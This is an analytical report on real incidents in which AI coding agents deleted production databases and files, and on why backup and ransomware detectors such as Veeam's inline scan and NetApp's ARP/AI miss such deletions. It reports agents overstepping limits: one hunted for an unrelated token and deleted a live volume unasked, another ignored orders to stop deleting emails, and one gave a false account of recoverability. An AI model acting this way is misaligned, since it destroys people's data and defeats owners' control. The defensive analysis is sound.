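PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent working on the company's code deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, responded the following Tuesday with a blog post by one of its engineers, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the command the agent ran but disagree about the backups and about whether PocketOS could have used a less powerful token.

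### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found credentials that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway keeps a service's data.

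To do that, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which programs use to manage what they host there. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request with the token, the volume's ID and the operation "volumeDelete". The API required no confirmation and immediately deleted the volume and the production database on it.

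Crane says the API call took nine seconds. Neither he nor Abdelwahab says how long the agent searched for the token before making it.

### What happened to the backups

The backups are commonly reported as lost too. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident summary marked as AI-generated, lists the loss of all backups, a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives much the same account. Both match what Crane could see when he wrote his post. The newest backup he could find was three months old, and he had used it to restore the database. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and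 emails.

Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, and Crane confirmed it (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The 30 hours cited in many reports is the time between the deletion and Crane's post. PocketOS was running again by then, but it did not have the last three months of data until Sunday.

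Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses hardware or a whole data center, even for customers who never set up their own backups. The agent's call set off a cascading delete, which removes a record and everything that depends on it. He says this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which leaves open whether PocketOS's own backups still existed. Railway's *Backups* page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway's fix included delaying the deletion of backups. Both suggest that the call did more than hide them. The disaster backups are therefore the more likely source of the recovered data, though Abdelwahab does not say which copies Railway used.

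Railway had given other customers much less encouraging answers. On April 13, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same API call the PocketOS agent would use eleven days later. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The next day, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked in *Volume accidentally overwritten* whether Railway had any copy of its own, and Railway's support bot replied that the company had no snapshots beyond the backups customers configure themselves.

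These answers are hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's description. Perhaps the disaster backups did not cover those volumes, or Railway uses them only in exceptional cases. Crane's case was exceptional in that his post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Customers can't plan to recover from a backup that the provider's support staff say doesn't exist.

### Whether a narrower token existed

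Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root". But Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, from a token for a whole account down to permissions that a user grants to a single outside application. Crane was wrong about environments, because a version of Railway's *Public API Reference* from before the incident already describes project tokens, which work only in one environment of one project.

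He was right that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation. No token could change domains without also being able to delete volumes, and none was read-only. In a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, a customer had asked for read-only tokens to use with AI agents. Months after the incident, the pinned answer to dimau in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* was that read-only tokens still did not exist.

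Crane's token had the broadest level of access, covering the whole account. According to Railway's *Public API* page, users get such a token by selecting "No workspace" when they create it. That option is easy to misread. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

A project token might not have protected the database either. If Crane had limited the token to staging, the API should have rejected the request to delete a production volume. But he needed the token to manage domains, and if those belonged to production services, it had to work in production, where it could presumably have deleted the volume too. Only limiting which operations the token could perform would have let him manage production domains without that risk.

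### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the volume's ID was shared between environments, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a written confession and treats it as proof that the agent knew its rules and broke them.

A language model answers such a question by generating new text from the conversation so far. The commands and the rules were probably still in that conversation, so the model could describe them correctly. But its reply is not a record of the computation that produced the deletion. When a distressed user asks a model to explain a disaster, the model will probably apologize and give a plausible reason, whether or not that reason played any part. The guess about staging may be right, but the reply is the only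 evidence for it.

An earlier deletion shows how misleading such replies can be. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a customer's database and then wrote that it had panicked. The agent also told the customer that he could not roll the database back. Vanlightly writes on his blog that the customer tried anyway and recovered his data.

Even the rule that Crane's agent quoted fits the case poorly. It forbids destructive "git commands", but git manages versions of code and has nothing to do with Railway's volumes. An investigator would need the written instructions to check whether another rule covered the deletion, and the editor's record of opened files and commands and Railway's log of API calls to establish what the agent did.

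### The usual ransomware signs

Most of the signs that ransomware detectors look for were missing. No outsider broke in. PocketOS had chosen the agent and given it the task. The agent needed no malware, since it sent the request with curl, a standard developer tool. It encrypted nothing, so an entropy detector would not have raised an alert. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, when a rule for activity outside business hours would not normally apply.

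A rule that counts deletions, like Elastic's for Azure, would not have helped either, because a single call deleted the live data and made the backups inaccessible to the owner.

Privilege escalation is harder to rule out, because the agent gained rights it did not start with. It had to look for a token before it could delete anything, and the one it found gave it control of a whole Railway account. Nobody changed the token's rights, so Railway had no new administrator or role assignment to log. The agent gained its rights by reading a file on a developer's machine, which a detector that watches for role changes would not register.

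The agent crossed the boundary between staging and production, which many companies treat as firm. The token was valid in both environments, so the agent triggered no failed login and no request for extra permission.

### A search for credentials by an authorized agent

The search for a token was the clearest warning before the deletion. MITRE's ATT&CK catalog has a separate category for credential access, which includes searching files for passwords and keys. JadePuffer's agent also searched for keys on the Langflow server, which was suspicious in itself because the agent wasn't authorized to be on the machine. PocketOS's agent, however, had permission to read the project's files and was dealing with mismatched credentials, so looking at credentials was a sensible first step.

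The agent overstepped when it took a token from an unrelated file and used it for something nobody had requested. This makes the search hard to turn into an alert. Coding agents open configuration files all the time, so an alert on every file containing a token would mostly produce false alarms. An alert on the token's use would be more specific, but it would fire only after the agent had sent the deletion request.

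Railway could not have detected the search because the token was on a developer's machine, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). A monitoring program on that machine might have recorded Cursor starting curl, and perhaps the full command, including the word "volumeDelete". Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether PocketOS used one. Such programs mainly look for malware and intruders, and it is normal for a code editor to start curl on a developer's computer. To save the database, the program would have had to recognize the command as destructive and block it before it ran.

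Cursor was in a better position, because the editor had access to the task, the files the agent opened and the command it was about to run. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails", which can stop commands that might alter or destroy production environments. Any guardrails that were active did not stop this command. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had set the editor to ask for approval before each command. A person who saw the request might have stopped it, or approved it believing that the volume belonged to staging. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

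PocketOS could also have kept the token off the machine, so that the agent had no chance to use it. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that the user does not have to store in a file. An agent that can also run commands on the developer's machine can still bypass the server and use any other token it finds there, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he says that, because the server offers only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

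An easy way to detect an agent's search for tokens is to leave a decoy token in a file and raise an alert when anyone tries to use it. No legitimate job needs the decoy, so false alarms should be rare. The decoy works only if the agent finds it before a real token and the alert automatically suspends the agent.

### Why the request looked routine to Railway

Railway's tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. The API checked that the token was valid and carried out the operation, as it would have for a build pipeline, an automated program that tests and deploys code. Pipelines sometimes have to delete things, such as temporary test environments, without a person confirming each deletion. The agent's request contained no explanation of its purpose and no sign that a language model had written it.

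Railway's workspace tokens authenticate as the workspace itself, according to Railway's documentation on access groups. If several people, pipelines and agents share a token, Railway can't tell from the token which of them made a request.

Recognizing AI agents would have solved only part of the problem. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on April 13 described it as their own mistake, and the API treated that request the same way as the agent's. Rate limits did not prevent either deletion. Railway currently allows 1,000 requests an hour on its Hobby plan and 10,000 on its Pro plan, which is enough to delete many volumes.

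Railway manages the services that use its volumes, so it could have checked whether a production service was running on this one. Crane suggests a warning for this case. The token's history could also have helped. If the token had only ever been used to change domains, its first deletion would have stood out, whoever was using it. A pipeline that regularly deletes test volumes would have earlier deletions in its history, so its deletions could go ahead. Neither account says whether Railway kept such a history. An alert would still have come too late, because the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway would have had to hold the request until someone confirmed it.

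### Near-zero dwell time

PocketOS had no intruder, so the closest equivalent to dwell time is the time between when the agent found the token and when it deleted the volume. That was probably short, since both happened in one session. Crane alerted two Railway executives on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but the volume was already gone.

Any protection therefore has to be in place before the agent starts work. Cooper made a similar point in a May interview, Latent Space's *Railway* (2026). He said that an agent working on production systems without safe ways to copy the data will destroy the database, "not a matter of if, but when". He proposes having agents work on temporary copies of production, a service his company wants to sell.

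Recovery is simpler without an intruder, because nobody has planted a backdoor and the newest surviving backup is normally clean. The owner should still choose a backup from before the agent's session, in case the agent changed any data before the deletion. Before restoring it, they need to stop the agent and revoke the token, or the agent could delete the new volume too.

The age of the newest surviving backup then matters more than how far back the backups go. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. The monthly copies help against an intruder who stays for weeks, but PocketOS needed only a copy from the previous night, stored where deleting the volume could not affect it. If Crane had kept a daily copy at another provider, he would have lost at most about a day of reservations that Saturday morning instead of three months' worth.

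Customers reached the same conclusion on Railway's forum. In document8n's thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, one of them recommended a scheduled job that exports the database to storage outside Railway. A later reply, apparently from Railway's staff, also advised keeping an off-site copy, because storage inside the same project is "not a real backup" if something takes down the whole project. The PocketOS incident suggests that the credentials for the outside storage should also not allow deleting old copies, since an agent can find those credentials too if they are in a file on the same developer's machine.

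### What the 48-hour soft delete covers

Railway had already introduced a way to undo volume deletions in August 2025 (Railway, 2025). When someone deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours and emailed the owner a link to restore it. This safeguard did not cover deletions through the API. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to those deletions, and Abdelwahab says it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

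This would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane knew about the deletion within minutes and would have had almost two days to reverse it. The change makes a late alert useful. If Railway sends the same email for API deletions, owners get an alert even without their own detector.

But 48 hours is shorter than a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the owner has until 4 p.m. on Sunday to recover it, and an analyst who reads the alert on Monday morning is too late. The owner of a live database will probably notice the outage sooner, but an archive that nobody opens at weekends could be permanently lost.

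The soft delete also covers only volumes that have been deleted. In *Production Data Loss*, a thread by muckenhammer-create (2026), a customer who had replaced a database volume in May was told that the old volume could be restored if they had deleted it. If they had wiped it, which empties a volume without removing it, there was "no path forward". In *Volume data loss*, pernorrgren reported in September that the tables in a database had become empty. Railway's bot answered that the volume was healthy and that the company could not recover the contents because the customer had never set up backups.

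| Cause of the loss | 48-hour soft delete | Railway's volume backups | Copy outside Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the volume | Works | Recoverable for a limited time | Works |
| Someone wipes the volume | Does not apply | Deleted with the data | Works |
| Someone empties the database tables | Does not apply | Work if the owner set them up | Works |

Railway's documentation explains that the dashboard and the public API use the same operations, so an agent with a token like Crane's could probably still wipe a volume. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also lists a separate call for deleting an individual backup, while the changelog announces the 48-hour period only for volumes. An agent with the database password could delete every row over an ordinary database connection, without a Railway token. Railway's delay would not apply, because the volume itself would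 not be deleted.

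## Three deletions by agents using access they had been given

PocketOS's agent had to find a token before it could delete anything. An agent that already has enough access could delete data without any earlier sign. In three other incidents from 2026, developers had given their agents all the access the agents used. Two of the three still produced some warning, though not the kind that ransomware detectors look for.

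### The DataTalks.Club course platform

On the night of February 26, an AI agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data and machine-learning engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, hosted the platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He gives a timeline of that night in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

He managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform uses a state file to list the resources it manages, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list.

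Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the same setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Grigorev had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources, and the agent started creating about a hundred where he expected five or six. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production platform. It then suggested "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to finish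 the job. Grigorev saw the suggestion and let the command run.

Fortune (2026) gives the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake explains only the duplicates, not the loss of the platform. With the laptop's original state file, the command should have deleted only the duplicates. It reached production because the missing file had been restored.

The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with the snapshots. AWS's event list showed the usual 2 a.m. snapshot, but Grigorev could not open it. AWS support told him that the API request had clearly specified deleting everything. In the interview, he says that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups. Support's answer suggests that this depends on the request, so it is worth checking whether a request would delete backups before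 giving an agent permission to send it.

As at PocketOS, the provider had a copy that the customer couldn't see. AWS confirmed this about 90 minutes after the deletion, once Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, but took 24 hours to restore the data. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that AWS restored everything, though a 2 a.m. snapshot would not include anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

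This is the best documented of the three cases. Grigorev had little reason to invent a mistake that is embarrassing for someone who teaches Terraform. His two accounts differ slightly on why the agent switched commands, but they agree on the sequence of events.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

The only source for the second case is a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *I broke something* that the developer had told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The agent had eleven repairs to make to software for analyzing historical options data, and the first ten went well. For the last one it had to rebuild a test copy of the project, so it wrote a script to delete the old copy.

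That copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another folder on the same computer. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the script was supposed to avoid symbolic links, a similar feature, but did not recognize junctions. It followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, more than 500 a second, including 48,218 it should have left alone.

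The closest thing to a backup was the project's Git history, but it was on the same computer and the script destroyed it too. Git still had the names of 7,221 files but not their contents. A copy on GitHub, which hosts such histories online, would have survived, but the developer admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub properly, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* reports that it is unclear how much he recovered.

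The file counts add up and the error is plausible, because a check for symbolic links can easily miss junctions. But news sites in several languages all relied on one user's post, so the number of articles doesn't make the claim more reliable.

### A television season and a home directory

In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, and reported that the broadcaster, TV4, denied it.

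TV4's explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster first said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that an AI agent had not acted on its own. By about 3 p.m., TV4 was blaming "the human factor" at Mastiff rather than AI. Lindqvist's statement could still be true if an agent was following someone's instructions, and Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that she did not rule out AI entirely. But the case can't count as evidence about AI agents, because nobody has said publicly which command deleted the files or what rights the supposed agent had.

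It is also unclear whether anyone deleted the backups. Lindqvist said only that Mastiff's backup had not worked. If it had never run properly, an alert on deleted backups would not have helped, but a test restore would have exposed the problem. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again, but TV4 has moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

The third deletion happened in August. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files left by his agents. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, including his home directory. The script correctly identified them as dangerous, but the test's own cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the home directory.

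Guillemot lost 700 GB, including a week's work. He had no daily backup, but he reconstructed most of the data from Git, session logs and Nix, a software package manager. The account is a press report of one developer's experience and lacks the detailed timeline that Grigorev published.

### Which kill-chain stages occurred

None of these three agents broke in, gained new rights, moved to another machine or encrypted anything. There was no intruder, so there was no dwell time to measure. Of the seven stages in the kill chain, only the last, actions on objectives, took place, and even that term fits loosely because nobody wanted to destroy the data.

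Two steps did look a little like earlier stages of an attack. Grigorev's agent listed his AWS resources to find the duplicates, much as Storm-0501 mapped its victim's cloud before deleting from it, but Grigorev had asked for this. In the 48,000-file case, the agent crossed from a test copy into live data, as PocketOS's agent had, but it stayed on one computer and used one account, so a lateral-movement detector had no login to examine.

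### Signs before the deletion

| Incident | Sign before the deletion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Course platform | Terraform planned about 100 new resources | Grigorev stopped the agent and ordered a cleanup |
| Course platform | The agent announced "terraform destroy" | Grigorev let it run |
| Home directory | Anthropic's software judged the script risky | The software switched to another model |
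| 48,000 files | None known, apart from the flaw in the script | None |

Grigorev noticed the first sign and reacted sensibly, but the cleanup he ordered led to the deletion. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to confirm. Grigorev mentions an "auto-approve" command in his timeline, which skips the confirmation. If he had read the list before the destroy command ran, he might have noticed that it included his production database.

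AWS's audit log would also have shown an unusual burst of new resources during that hour, followed by the deletion of some of them. A rule that counts deletions might have raised an alert then, but Grigorev would have had good reason to dismiss it, because the agent was deleting the duplicates as instructed. A rule that covered only the production database would have avoided this false alarm, but it would have fired only once the destroy command was running.

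In Guillemot's case, an automated safeguard reacted before any damage occurred. While Claude Fable, the model he had started with, was reviewing the script, Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have caught the error, though that is hard to know. Changing the model did not stop the test from running with full access to his files. An isolated environment would have protected them whichever model ran the test.

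Only the 48,000-file case fits the idea of an agent that gives no warning before it deletes files. Someone who knew about junctions could have spotted the flaw by reading the script, but a monitoring program would have had nothing unusual to record until the first live file disappeared.

### How the owners found out

None of the three owners is known to have learned of the loss from a security product. Grigorev refreshed his website and it didn't load. He opened the AWS console, found the database gone and asked the agent where it was. The agent told him it had been deleted.

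Grigorev couldn't tell from the broken website whether the backups still existed. He told Rootly that he didn't panic at first because he was counting on the 2 a.m. snapshot. He learned that the snapshots were gone only when he tried to use one.

He has since added a nightly check that would expose such a loss sooner. At about 3 a.m., an automated job creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. If the backup is missing or damaged, the job fails, whatever the cause. He also keeps copies in storage that Terraform does not manage, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

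In the 48,000-file case, the agent itself reported its mistake. It addressed the developer by name, told him to stop and read, and wrote "I broke something." In August, another developer's agent deleted his profile directory during a routine backup and replied "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. An owner should act on such a message at once but shouldn't rely on getting one, because the agent has to notice its mistake first. The agent's claim about whether the data can be recovered also needs checking, as the Replit case showed.

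Guillemot noticed the deletion while it was running but stopped the process too late. Watching an agent helps little if the person can't stop it in time. In February, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after a trial on a test account had gone well. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* reports that the agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she ordered it to stop. Methods that don't depend on the agent obeying, such as ending the process or revoking its credentials, are safer than an instruction in the chat. They wouldn't have helped Grigorev, because he believed the command was the right one as he watched it run.

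### Why reported incidents are a biased sample

People are more likely to write about a large, sudden loss than a small one, and the press is more interested when an AI agent is involved. Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that Grigorev's records were "nuked in an instant", although he had them back a day later. The television story spread internationally even though TV4 denied it on the day it appeared.

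Smaller losses may be reported only in a bug tracker. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (2026) describes three separate reports, filed between April 25 and May 8, of Claude Code destroying work that users had not yet committed to Git. Failed deletions are even less likely to become public, because an owner has little to report when a resource lock stops an agent. Published incidents therefore probably make such protections look less effective than they are.

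Claude was involved in all three deletions, but that may only reflect how many developers use it. To compare it with other agents, a researcher would need to know how many of each agent's sessions end without loss, and incident reports don't include that number. The three owners were also individual developers, who seldom have the backup monitoring products that large companies buy, so we can learn little from their cases about how well those products would have worked.

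All three owners noticed the loss of something they were using, which is the most important bias in these cases where backups are concerned. If an agent deletes only old snapshots, the logs needed to identify it may have expired by the time the owner finds out, and the incident may never be reported as an AI agent's work.

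## Entropy alerts: Veeam inline scan and NetApp ARP/AI

An owner who rarely opens a backup depends on software to detect problems with it. Many backup and storage products check for encryption by measuring entropy, which is high in encrypted data. Veeam's inline scan does this while a machine's data is being copied into a backup, and NetApp's ARP/AI does it while applications write to a storage system. Both can catch ransomware that encrypts files, but they are much less useful when an agent deletes or overwrites data. If ARP/AI misses an attack, some recovery copies also expire sooner.

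### Calculating entropy

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how unpredictable a sequence of symbols is, based on how often each symbol appears. The formula is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the sequence that one symbol makes up, and Σ means adding up the results for all the symbols. Suppose a file contains only four symbols. A makes up 50 percent of it, B 25 percent, and C and D 12.5 percent each. The base-2 logarithms of these shares are −1, −2, −3 and −3, so:

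H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits per symbol

If all four symbols were equally common, the result would be 2 bits, the maximum for four symbols. A byte has 256 possible values, so the maximum for a file is log₂ 256, or 8 bits per byte. Good encryption makes all 256 values about equally common, so the entropy of an encrypted file is very close to that maximum.

The same file can end up in quite different states, and only one of them raises its entropy:

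| State of the file | Typical entropy in bits per byte | Does entropy rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English text | 4 to 5 | Starting point |
| Encrypted | Close to 8 | Yes |
| Deleted | No bytes to measure | No |
| Overwritten with zeros | 0 | No, it falls |
| Overwritten with plausible but wrong records | About the same as before | No |

A file of zeros has an entropy of 0 because it contains only one symbol. A detector could in principle flag a drop in entropy, but the alerts that Veeam and NetApp document respond to increases.

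Wrong records are harder to detect because the entropy formula uses only the frequency of each byte, not the bytes' order or meaning. If an agent swaps two customers' balances, the file contains the same bytes in a different order. Its entropy doesn't change, so a more sensitive threshold would not help.

### Why backup files already score near 8

Compression shrinks a file by replacing predictable patterns with shorter codes. The result has few patterns left, so its entropy is also close to 8. Photos, videos and ZIP archives are compressed this way. Backup programs also usually compress their files, and often encrypt them, so a healthy backup file can look much like one that ransomware has encrypted, and its entropy would barely change if ransomware did encrypt it.

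NetApp describes the same problem for live data in *Understanding Autonomous Ransomware Protection snapshot protection and attack detection*, which mostly covers an older version of its detector. By default, that version treats a doubling of the share of high-entropy writes as unusual. It reacts at 16 percent if the normal share is 8 percent, but if the normal share is 98 percent, the share can't rise noticeably, so the detector can't recognize a surge.

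An entropy detector therefore works best on data that is not normally compressed or encrypted, and it has to examine that data before a backup program compresses it.

### What Veeam's inline scan records

Veeam's *How Inline Scan Works* describes how the company's backup program, Veeam Backup & Replication, examines blocks of data during a backup job and creates an index file for each disk. For every block, the index records signs of encryption, file types, ransom notes and onion addresses, which lead to sites on the anonymous Tor network where ransomware groups often negotiate payment. The index also includes basic facts about the disk, such as its name, size and partition table.

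When the job finishes, another part of the program compares the new index with the one from the oldest restore point in the past 25 hours. If there are no restore points from that period, it uses the most recent one from the past 30 days.

For a server with nightly backups, the scan normally compares the newest data with the previous night's. With hourly backups, it still uses data from about a day earlier, so encryption that spreads during a working day counts as one large change instead of many small ones.

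According to Veeam's *Inline Scan*, the scan can raise an event when the amount of encrypted data exceeds a limit that depends on the sensitivity the administrator has chosen, or when the new restore point contains more onion addresses or known ransom notes than the earlier one. The scan recognizes notes from two ransomware groups, Medusa and Clop. When it detects something, it marks the machine as suspicious.

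Administrators have to turn the scan on. It is disabled by default after both installation and upgrades, according to Veeam's documentation for version 13.0.1, which also warns that the scan uses an average of 10 to 15 percent more processor capacity on the server that does the copying. In July 2026, Veeam's *Encryption Detection* still instructed users of version 13.1.2 to tick a box to enable it. A company can therefore own the detector without using it, and in that case a missing alert is not evidence of how well the method works.

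The scan runs only during a backup. If ransomware encrypts a server at 9 a.m. and the next backup starts at 2 a.m., the event can't arrive for at least 17 hours. That is too late to stop the encryption but usually early enough to choose a good restore point, unless the attackers destroyed the backups first, as they did in the intrusion Mandiant reconstructed.

### Why the scan misses deleted restore points

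If an agent deletes all of a server's restore points but leaves the server itself alone, the inline scan does nothing until the next backup creates a new restore point to examine. The scan's result then depends on whether the earlier index files still exist. Veeam stores these files in a catalog on the backup server but does not specify whether deleting a restore point also removes its index.

If Monday's index is still there, the program compares the two nights and finds an ordinary day's changes, because nobody touched the server's files. If the index is gone, the program reads the whole disk, creates a new index and saves it, without analyzing it, as the starting point for the next comparison. In both cases the scan works as documented but raises no event.

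Reading the whole disk makes the backup job take longer than usual, and an administrator might wonder why. But adding a new disk to a virtual machine also slows the job, so a slow job would be weak evidence. If the agent also deleted the backup job, there would be no new restore point and no scan.

The scan also raises no alert when files are deleted from the server. Vladimir, a Veeam employee, explained on the company's forum that the scan reads blocks of data, while the feature that looks for deleted files uses "a completely different detection mechanism". Veeam's *Configuring Malware Detection Using Web UI* lists a separate switch for each feature, so someone who turns on only "Inline entropy analysis" gets no alert when an agent deletes thousands of files.

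In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, a nightly Veeam backup stored on another machine could have saved nearly all the developer's work, but the inline scan would not have helped.

### How ARP/AI judges incoming data

NetApp's storage operating system, ONTAP, has included Autonomous Ransomware Protection with AI (ARP/AI) since version 9.16.1. ARP/AI runs on the storage system itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the next backup. NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP ARP/AI (ONTAP 9.16.1 and later)* describes a machine-learning model that classifies incoming data as encrypted or plain text and combines several entropy measurements with patterns of file activity. NetApp trained the model on files from before and after simulated ransomware attacks.

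Warning triggers depend on the type of storage. On volumes that hold shared files, the storage system can see each file's name. For these volumes, NetApp's *Manage ONTAP ARP/AI attack detection parameters* lists two triggers: high-entropy data, and several files with the same extension, one new to that volume. In the example settings, five such files within 48 hours are enough.

Other volumes appear to a server as ordinary disks. The server organizes the files and ONTAP handles only blocks of data, so ARP/AI calculates what share of the new data looks encrypted. It collects these statistics in ten-minute intervals and raises an alert when the share exceeds a threshold learned from the volume, according to NetApp's *Autonomous Ransomware Protection* (2026). ARP/AI takes two to four weeks to learn this threshold and uses a more cautious one in the meantime.

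Ten minutes is much better than 17 hours, but the improvement applies only to encryption. If an agent replaces correct prices with wrong ones, the new data looks as ordinary as the old. If it deletes a database table, the database may write a few records of the deletion, but these are not encrypted either.

Deleted files are a partial exception, because on shared-file volumes the older detector also counts how many files users create, rename and delete. If deletions reach twice their normal peak, ONTAP takes a snapshot and keeps it for five days, but it doesn't raise an alert because NetApp expects too many false alarms. In NetApp's example, a volume has a normal peak of 80 deletions a minute, so the limit would be 160. The script in the 48,000-file case deleted 55,550 files, including those it was supposed to delete, at about 32,000 a minute, some 200 times that limit.

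Such a snapshot may still come too late, because it preserves only what is still on the volume when ONTAP takes it, and that script finished in 103 seconds. NetApp also advises against using the detector for workloads that create or delete hundreds of thousands of files in a few seconds. It gives test and development systems as an example, and coding agents often work on these systems.

It is unclear whether ARP/AI still takes snapshots after a surge in deletions. NetApp's February 2026 manual lists this trigger only for version 9.15.1 and earlier. But the current settings include detection based on the rate of deletion, and NetApp's *Configure ONTAP ARP/AI snapshot response policies and settings* includes a retention period for surge snapshots in version 9.16.1 and later. An administrator who wants to rely on this feature should delete many files from a test volume and check whether ARP/AI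 takes a snapshot.

### The snapshot expires when the detector stays silent

Besides sending alerts, ARP/AI has taken a snapshot every four hours since version 9.17.1, whether or not anything looks wrong. It locks these snapshots so that even an administrator can't delete them individually. NetApp's *Unable to Delete ARP snapshot on SVMDR volume* describes ONTAP rejecting such a deletion even when the administrator used the "force" option.

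Locked snapshots are useful protection against a credentialed agent. An agent with administrator rights might delete every ordinary snapshot it can find, but the storage system would block deletion of the locked ones until they expired. This protection doesn't depend on the detector recognizing the agent's actions.

ONTAP normally keeps these snapshots for only 12 hours in version 9.19.1 and earlier. In version 9.20.1 the default fell to seven hours, according to NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP Autonomous Ransomware Protection*. If ARP/AI confirms an attack, it keeps the snapshots from before the attack for longer. On shared-file volumes, they stay until an administrator reviews the alert, then for another seven days if the attack was real or 24 hours if it was a false alarm. On volumes that act as disks, they stay for ten days by default.

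The longer retention depends on the detector. When the detector is silent, ONTAP has no reason to keep the snapshot that could undo the damage, and deletes it on the normal schedule. Suppose ONTAP takes a snapshot at 4 p.m. on a Friday and something damages the data at 5 p.m.:

| What happens at 5 p.m. | ARP/AI raises an alert | When the 4 p.m. snapshot expires |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware encrypts shared files | Yes | After an administrator reviews the alert |
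| Ransomware encrypts a volume that acts as a disk | Yes | After ten days |
| An agent writes wrong records, 12-hour retention | No | Saturday, 4 a.m. |
| An agent writes wrong records, seven-hour retention | No | Friday, 11 p.m. |

How long the newest snapshot from before the damage survives depends on when the damage occurs. Snapshots are four hours apart, so the newest one is between zero and four hours old at that moment. It survives another eight to 12 hours with 12-hour retention, or three to seven hours with seven-hour retention. Under either setting, it is gone by the time an owner finds the error on Monday morning.

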